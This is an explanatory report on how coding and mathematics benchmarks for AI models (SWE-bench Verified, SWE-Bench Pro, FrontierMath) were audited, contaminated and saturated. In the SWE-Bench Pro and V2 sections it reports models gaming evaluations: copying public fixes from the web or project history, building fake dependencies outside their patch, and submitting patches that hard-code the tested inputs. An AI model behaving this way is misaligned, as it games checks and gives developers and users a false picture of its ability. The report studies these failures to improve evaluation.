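MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA each have an answer key. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests instead, because there are many ways to fix a bug.

### How a bug report becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from GitHub, a website where open-source projects host their code. Users report bugs and request features by opening "issues". To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

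Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the human fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

As on SWE-Bench Pro, each task is graded with two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests check that the issue is fixed, and pass-to-pass tests check that the rest of the code still works. The model is given the issue and the old code but not the tests. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has about 438,000 lines, and the human fix changes about 33 of them.

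The fail-to-pass tests accompanied one particular human fix and were meant to check it. They were not designed to accept every other correct solution or to catch every wrong one.

### The 2024 review

One task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn shows the problem. The issue reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. To pass, a solution must produce a warning with the exact wording the programmers settled on while discussing the pull request. The model is not given that discussion.

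OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers checked 1,699 random tasks from the original set for unclear issue descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid fixes. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three rated it 2 or 3 on either scale, or reported another major fault. Developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests.

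OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. To cut these to 500, it kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and sampled the rest at random.

GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Dropping hard tasks would also have raised its score, but OpenAI found that scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty. This suggests that most of the removed tasks were close to impossible.

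The remaining tasks are a narrow sample of programming work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, report that developers expected 91% of them to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain said in advance that they would take saturation as strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own.

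### From 2% to 81%

| Date | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench, 2,294 tasks | 1.96% (Claude 2, the best of the models tested) |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench, 2,294 tasks | 20% (best on the leaderboard) |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 33.2% (GPT-4o) |
| August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (best reported) |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% (best reported) |

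Part of the early rise in scores came from better harnesses. Claude 2 couldn't explore the code or run anything. A search program chose which files to show it. When Jimenez and colleagues instead gave it the files changed in the human-written fix, it solved 4.8% of the tasks. Later models worked in harnesses that let them open files, edit them and run commands. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4's score on an easier subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the harness.

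The 2% and 81% scores also aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark changed between them. GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI removed the faulty tasks.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

The best score rose by only six points between August 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI ran its reasoning model o3 on the benchmark 64 times independently and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

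They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or 82 tasks.

| Result of the review | Share of the 138 | Number of tasks | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | The tests require particular implementation details, so they reject other correct fixes |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | Faults that fit neither group |
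| No serious fault | 40.6% | 56 | The task appears to be hard but fair |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. The issue is a request for pylint to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The human fix added a function called "get_annotation", and the tests import it by name, although the name isn't in the issue. A model can add the feature correctly, name its function something else, and fail before the tests have checked anything.

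In one task from sympy, an algebra library, the tests cover more than the task description does. The human fix resolved three separate issues with one function, but the description covers only the third. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 review, in which an objection from any one of three developers was enough to remove a task. Such faults seem hard to spot by reading alone. OpenAI found them after it had a list of tasks that a strong model kept failing.

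### The highest score a model should reach

If no solver could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the ceiling would be:

(500 − 82) / 500 = 418 / 500 = 83.6%

The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, or about 404 tasks, 14 below that ceiling. One would therefore expect the slowdown that prompted the audit even if models were still improving quickly.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 struggled with, but this makes little difference to the ceiling. Because o3 reliably passed the other 362, any faults in those tasks probably let wrong solutions pass rather than making correct ones fail.

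More importantly, faulty tasks aren't always impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, a model that solved them and every sound task would score 89.8%. A model that solved those 31 and scored 80.9% overall would have solved only about 374 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%. A score well above 83.6% would suggest that a model had information missing from the task descriptions, but a model with a lower score could have had it too.

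Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five entries on the leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks implied that about 6% of the benchmark was invalid. Including tasks that only one or two entries had solved, at the same rate, raised the estimate to 10%.

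OpenAI's figure, 82 of 500, is 16.4%. The number of reviewers probably explains some of the difference. Brand and Denain say they were strict and counted doubtful cases as invalid, but OpenAI had at least six engineers on each task, so it had more chances to notice a fault. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the difference, since tasks that five entries all failed should contain more faults than tasks that one model failed some of the time. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, still gives the estimate of 5% to 10%, although Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

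### What recalling a fix does and doesn't prove

The audit also tried to get models to repeat benchmark solutions from memory. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, the human fix and the tests, and could spend 15 turns on each task, changing its approach as it learned what worked. A judge model rated how much specific information each reply contained, and another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

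All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one Django issue, named the correct class and method and the exact condition that the fix added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

Recall of this kind is good evidence that the text was in the training data. It's weaker evidence that the model had seen the benchmark, because each fix is also in the project's public code and history. It also doesn't show how the model solved the task. A model may remember a two-line change that it could easily have worked out without remembering it, and many of these fixes are about that size. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so we can't use the probe to estimate how much memory raised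 the scores.

One Django task offers better evidence that a model relied on memory. Its tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1. It was using knowledge of a later release to satisfy a test it couldn't see, and it would probably have failed the task on skill alone.

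Memorization and faulty tests therefore make each other worse. Remembering the fix helps a model only a little on a well-described task, but it may be the only way to solve a task with an unstated requirement. As models reach the ceiling, the remaining points come increasingly from such tasks. This supports OpenAI's claim that recent gains reflect exposure to the benchmark. It has much less bearing on the earlier rise from 33% to 75%, which could have come entirely from sound tasks.

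### Whether maintainers would merge the code

A patch, the set of code changes a model submits, can pass all the tests and still be code that a project's maintainers would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, whose projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They reviewed 296 patches from five models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025. They accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told who or what had written it.

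The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers differ about style, and a project's standards change, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 points lower than the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

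The adjustment depends on only 47 human fixes. A 95% interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. The gap between the test score and the adjusted score would be large across that interval, ranging from about 16 points at 54% to about 29 at 80%.

Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code, and for failing to fix the issue. The last reason is the most serious for the benchmark, because it means the tests passed a fix that didn't work. Maintainers accepted patches from Claude Opus 4 hardly more often than patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected patches were working code that was badly written. The gain from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from better code quality.

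METR also found that the adjusted scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. This finding is much less certain, as the table shows. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample | Test score minus adjusted merge score, in points | How much faster the test score rose, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
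| scikit-learn tasks | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx tasks | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest tasks | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap in level appears in every row. The difference in trend isn't statistically significant at 5% for the full sample, shrinks by more than half without GPT-5, and reverses for scikit-learn. METR calls it weak evidence, which seems right.

METR also converted both scores into time horizons, using the developers' estimates of how long each task takes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. Most of the tasks are short and similar in length, so both numbers involve extrapolation. METR trusts only the finding that the tests give a much longer horizon.

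METR concludes that someone who reads a 60% score as "this model can resolve 60% of real issues" will overestimate how useful the model is without human help. It doesn't claim that models are unable to write code that maintainers would accept. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a pull request after review. Better instructions about a project's style might fix many of the rejected patches. The reviewers worked without the automated checks they normally rely on, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. The study covers three projects and one harness, and its newest model is a year old.

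### Do the tests often reject good patches?

METR's main analysis counts a patch as unacceptable if it failed the tests. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). This looks hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that dozens of tasks have tests that reject correct solutions.

Differences between the samples explain some of the conflict. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, which is where unfair tests should be most common. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, and METR says it didn't select them at random. Some came from weaker models, which fail many tasks that have nothing wrong with them. The sample is also so small that, even if it had been random, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

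Another difference is that OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a particular patch. The maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human-written fixes.

As a rough estimate, about 10 of METR's 27 issues should have had faulty tests. The average model in the study failed about 42% of tasks, which would be 210 of the 500, and at most 82 of those (39%) are on OpenAI's faulty list. If all the failed patches for those issues had been correct, and maintainers had merged them as often as human fixes, they would have accepted about seven. If half had been correct, they would have accepted three or four, with about a one in nine chance of accepting one or none.

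So the results are compatible only if many of the patches that failed on faulty tasks were also wrong in some other way, which is plausible for models from 2024 and early 2025. Faulty tests would then have lowered those models' scores by less than OpenAI's count suggests, and would have a larger effect on stronger models.

METR's main finding holds even if OpenAI is right about every task. If the tests had rejected a mergeable patch on all 82 faulty tasks, METR's adjusted merge scores would rise by about 16 points, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 8. The tests can also be too strict and too lenient at once, since a test that requires a particular function name doesn't check the quality of the function.

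### SWE-Bench Pro: the same problems in a harder test

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale Labs had designed it to be harder and less prone to leaks. Its public set has 731 tasks in several programming languages, and the human fixes often change several files. A professional engineer reviewed every task, clarified its description and removed ambiguous tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

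Scale Labs reported that GPT-5 had the best score at launch, 23.3%. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because a new audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

OpenAI used models more heavily in this audit. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

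The ceiling on scores is above 70%, even though 30% of the tasks are broken, because some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete solutions. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in that group, and the engineers put 9.4%. Without those, 23% to 25% of tasks may reject correct solutions, which puts the ceiling between 75% and 77%. The best score, 80.3%, was already above that by roughly 25 to 40 tasks, on which models must have guessed a hidden requirement, got lucky, or found out the answer.

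### Looking up the answer

Many models were looking up the answer. All the bugs in these benchmarks have been fixed in public, so a model that can run commands may be able to find the fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works on the AI code editor Cursor, measured how often this happens. He had an AI auditor read all 731 attempts that Claude Opus 4.8 made at SWE-Bench Pro on its highest effort setting, without telling the auditor which had passed.

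In 57% of the attempts, the model found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and copied it nearly word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history, which still contained the future fix in these test images. Overall, 63% of its successful solutions came from retrieving the fix.

Jain then reran the benchmark with the history removed and internet access restricted.

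| Model | Standard set-up | History removed, internet restricted | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (highest effort) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | under 1 |

Cursor has a private benchmark, which gives it a reason to criticise public ones. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop, so the result is hardly self-serving. Other organisations have also found the leak. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety published examples of models using both routes. After closing the routes in its own copy of the benchmark, it tested GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's harness and measured 54.7%, where OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Jain likewise found smaller drops for GPT models than for the newest Claude models on a related benchmark in several programming languages.

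A model that copies a fix may still have been able to write one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 637 tasks in the standard set-up, and retrieved the fix for about 400 of them. When it could no longer retrieve fixes, it solved about 103 fewer. If all the lost tasks were among those 400, it could solve about three quarters of the 400 by itself. The benchmark's makers found something similar with another frontier model, which had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked GitHub, it still solved 237 of those (68%).

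The sealed score of 73.0% is also just below the ceiling of 75% to 77% that follows from OpenAI's audit, while the open score of 87.1% is far above it. This fits the idea that lookups helped models pass the broken tasks. But 73.0% is still about 50 points higher than GPT-5's score at launch, a gap that lookups alone can't explain. Some of it may come from training data, since the tasks are public, and the harnesses also differed.

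The effect of this leak on SWE-bench Verified is less clear. Epoch AI blocks the internet and deletes later history when it runs that benchmark, but developers choose their own setups for the scores they announce.

Private tasks would be a better check, since models can't look them up. SWE-Bench Pro includes some from companies' private codebases. Scale Labs reports that in one round of tests, the best models solved fewer than 45% of the public tasks and fewer than 20% of the private ones. The gap could come from public tasks leaking into training data, or from the private code being harder or less conventional.

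### The repaired version

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tried to fix the benchmark instead of replacing it. The team, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the faults that AI audits had flagged. When the team rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its fix had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team never changed a test to suit an instruction, and dropped the task if the fault was in the tests.

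They also block all internet access except the connection to the model, and they grade each patch on a clean copy of the software. The clean copy proved necessary because some models that couldn't download a software component they needed built a fake one outside their patch. Those patches passed in the model's own workspace but failed in the clean copy.

The repaired benchmark was already saturated at the top when it was released. On the 642 remaining tasks, eleven systems score between 87.2% and 99.4%, and the top scorer, Claude Opus 5, fails only four. On a set of 51 harder tasks, their scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even those tasks don't separate the top four.

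Many of the earlier failures disappeared once engineers had repaired the tasks, which is fairly strong evidence that the saturation reflects AI progress. Every model configuration tried had failed the old version of 18 of the 27 tasks with rewritten instructions. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 27. In one task, the tests expected an app's name without its ".app" ending, but the instructions didn't mention this. After engineers added a sentence to the instructions, five systems solved the task, which none had solved before. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the fixes. They may have memorized them, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge, because all the fixes were public before developers trained the models.

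The tests also still let wrong code through. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 of the 642 tasks and found wrong patches that passed on 23 of them. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but contained only a list of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted input, but rejected only the two inputs in the tests. These patches don't show what Claude Opus 5 submitted, but they do show that a pass on those 23 tasks isn't enough to establish that its code works.

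## FrontierMath: unpublished research-level problems

The questions in MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA and SWE-bench Verified are public, so leaks were hard to rule out. Elliot Glazer and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to avoid leaks with FrontierMath, released in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed new problems, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private. According to QbitAI, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in the first tests. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the research-level problems and thought the hardest might resist AI for several years.

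The 300 original problems come in three tiers, from hard undergraduate and olympiad problems to the exploratory research of an early PhD. In July 2025, Epoch AI added 50 harder problems as Tier 4. Professors and postdocs wrote most of them. Each author spent several weeks on a small research project in their own field, then condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer. At launch, models had together solved three of the 50, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the others for decades.

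These origins make it hard to call the problems shallow, but the scoring is simple. Epoch AI explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that a model can reason and run Python code, using up to one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The model doesn't have to prove that its answer is right.

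### OpenAI's access to the problems

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 original problems and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a planned holdout. Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was funding the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted the organization should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

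The two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. A commenter on the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* wanted a written commitment, since breaking it would carry more legal risk. But a developer could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use them to choose between versions of a model, which can also inflate a score.

OpenAI's early results added to the suspicion. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported o3-mini solving over 32% of the problems, while Epoch AI's own test gave 11%. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI listed possible innocent reasons for such differences. OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, and it tested on 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290.

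### Scores on the held-out problems

Epoch AI's main safeguard is to withhold part of the test from OpenAI. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, but not the other 20. If this access had inflated OpenAI's scores, its models should do better on the 28 than on the 20 it lacks.

Epoch AI published the comparison for three OpenAI models. *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers GPT-5 Pro, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* covers GPT-5.2 Pro, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* covers GPT-5.4 Pro.

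| Model | Solved, of 48 | Solved of the 28 that OpenAI has | Solved of the 20 held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (at least once in two runs) | 8 | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three models did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's results that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", which is fair. But if the two groups of problems were equally hard for that model, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The unseen problems are therefore probably easier, which could hide some benefit from OpenAI's access to the others. Comparing this gap with the gap for Google's or Anthropic's models would help, since neither company has the 28 solutions that OpenAI has.

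On Tiers 1–3, the difference went the other way, with GPT-5.4 Pro solving 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI reports that this difference isn't statistically significant. With only 53 held-out solutions, its standard error is about 8 points, so the comparison can't exclude a moderate effect.

### From about 5% to 97.6%

The next table gives some of the leading Tier 4 scores. The launch score and the three scores on the corrected set come from QbitAI.

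| Model | Score | Set of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original, after fixes to two problems |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected, June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected, June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected, June 2026 |

The jump from 38% to 83% coincides with a change in the test. OpenAI had found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, and Epoch AI started its own audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

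The final count was higher. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 147, or 42%. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven.

If no model could get credit for the 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the original Tier 4 was 31 out of 50, or 62%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% by solving 18 of the 48 private problems, of which 29 to 31 were sound, so it may have solved about 60% of the sound ones. By this estimate, repairing the problems accounts for up to half of the jump from 38% to 83%, and better models account for the rest. The repair explains less if models could still earn points on some of the faulty problems.

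Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the correction raised all models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. The errors therefore seem to have made the models look less capable than they were, with less effect on comparisons between them.

Other changes affect the comparison. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out. Its staff tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical trouble with the usual harness. They also ran GPT-5 Pro by hand, with web search on. Epoch AI considers searching legitimate because the problems aren't public and mathematicians look up papers too.

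A 42% error rate is far above the 6.5% that Gema and colleagues found in MMLU. Keeping the problems private protects them from leaks, but few outsiders can then report mistakes. The problems are also hard to check because the most difficult ones take a specialist several days.

Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. That score matches 40 correct answers out of 41, and 41 of the 43 problems left after the revision are private. If the run covered all 41, Astra missed at most one of the problems held back from OpenAI. At least 13 of the 20 held-back problems must have remained after the revision, so memorised solutions can't explain the result.

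The same score is a poor measure of Astra's lead over other models. By the Wilson formula used for GPQA, the 95% interval for 40 out of 41 is about 87% to 99.6%, which includes Claude Fable 5's score.

Epoch AI called Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, after Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved. This standard counts any problem that any model has solved in any attempt, so it is easier to meet than solving the whole set in one run. By the same standard, models had solved 20 of 48 problems when GPT-5.4 Pro came out.

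### Right answers without proofs

A model can reach a correct answer without memorising it or working out why it is correct. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number of regions you can make by joining 20 points on a circle with straight lines. For one to five points, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A solver who assumes that the number keeps doubling will wrongly answer 524,288, but one who fits a fourth-degree polynomial to the same five numbers will correctly answer 5,036. The second solver would get full marks on a test like FrontierMath without proving anything.

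Models have used methods like this. At Tier 4's launch, they solved three problems by making correct assumptions that they hadn't properly justified. Jay Pantone, a combinatorialist at Marquette University, read GPT-5-series models' solutions to two of his problems. He judged them valid, but Epoch AI reports that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

The same habit also leads to wrong answers. One problem was still unsolved in January 2026, and its author thought models failed because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When he needed to prove it in his own research, he found that the truth was more subtle.

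Other mathematicians were more positive about GPT-5.2 Pro. After the model solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, and it solved that too. The second solution is better evidence of understanding, because a lucky guess on the original problem would be unlikely to work on the new one. The number theorist Ken Ono was generally favourable about a solution to his problem, though he found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Dan Romik, another number theorist, was impressed by the solution to his.

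GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem using a different kind of shortcut. In Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed. Finding an obscure, relevant paper is a useful research skill, but the preprint made the problem easier than its author had intended.

The last Tier 4 problem was also Pantone's. According to QbitAI, he said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own. He added that he now found it hard to be surprised.

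These comments cover only a few problems, and Epoch AI chose most of the ones it published. They suggest that newer models rely less on shortcuts, but they can't show how many of Astra's 40 answers rested on sound arguments.

First Proof, a project that asked models for full written proofs, tested that ability more directly. Its mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. In the second round, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 proofs from four AI systems without knowing who had written them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Models could evidently write acceptable research-level proofs, though the count uses the best result from several systems on each problem.

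### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no known solution, so a model can't have memorised the answer. Epoch AI's Open Problems set contains problems for which a computer program can check a proposed solution, such as a particular graph or polynomial. Most open problems can't be checked this way because they ask for a proof of a general statement. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems in the set.

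FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, requires models to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. He picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open, choosing those he thought most interesting and difficult. Each had to be one whose solution, if found by a human, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

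Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and it could prove or disprove the conjecture. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because the attempt had cost $405.

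Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought its total to five. Epoch AI reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that all the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
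| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Astra solved two of the conjectures on every attempt but failed all 172 attempts at 56 others. Its six disproofs of conjecture 74 seem to contain three distinct arguments, as do its four proofs of conjecture 126. A model recalling one hidden text would probably have repeated the same argument.

Conjecture 1, from 1931, is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. It concerns sets of n different whole numbers, none larger than N, in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that N can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets with N at about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that N can be below any fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, though its proof doesn't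 show how large n has to be.

Bloom worked through this proof and recast it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski think the solutions are correct but say that mathematicians haven't yet "digested" them. A small, overlooked adjustment to known methods can solve an open problem, so a solution doesn't necessarily contain a major new idea. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, notes that although the Lean software can confirm a proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Bloom did this for the statements Epoch AI had written with AI.

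The 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, while the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Much of that code derived a known result that Lean's library didn't yet include. Tier 4 overstates that ability by accepting an answer with no proof. The difference between 97.6% and 3% therefore reflects the proof requirement and the budget as well as the harder problems.

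The number of solved conjectures has since risen quickly, reaching 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. These outside solutions don't count towards any model's benchmark score, because the models didn't work under Epoch AI's fixed budget. But Bloom had chosen the list in advance, so OpenAI couldn't have picked only problems that were easy for its model.

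The published proofs can now enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. For a model trained after October 2026, that would leave at most 51 conjectures.

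## Saturation across many benchmarks, and whether it is speeding up

FrontierMath's problems were new, expert-written and mostly private, yet models saturated its hardest tier. Researchers have compared many benchmarks to find out whether this is typical.

In 2022, Ott and colleagues made an early attempt to map progress on benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Akhtar and colleagues cite that study for the observation that scores on popular benchmarks often rise quickly after release and then level off. They add that the study neither defined saturation numerically nor looked for its causes, and they set out to do both.

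### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five documents and had an up-to-date leaderboard, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The final 60 were between one month and 114 months old. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties.

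By their index, which compares the gap between first and fifth place with the expected noise, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Models had not necessarily solved those 29, because noise is largest for middling scores, so the index can be higher when models are stuck than when they are nearly perfect. On a 500-item test, first- and fifth-place scores of 60% and 56% give an index of 0.93 (very high saturation), while scores of 99% and 95% give 0.54 (moderate).

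Majumdar applied the same index to different types of task and found this pattern in real data. All the highly saturated maths benchmarks had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one were highly saturated.

The next table summarises what Akhtar and colleagues found about each property.

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Finding | Weakness |
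|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Three age groups | Older ones are more often saturated | The trend isn't statistically significant |
| Number of items | All 60 | Larger tests are less saturated | The index formula already includes the number of items |
| Who wrote it | Experts, crowd workers or software | Expert-written tests are less saturated at similar ages | The groups differ in age, and the software-written tests are recent |
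| Access | 56 public, 4 private | No measurable difference | Only four are private |
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference | Format can still inflate scores without bringing the leaders closer together |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests are more often saturated | The multilingual tests are 16 months younger on average |
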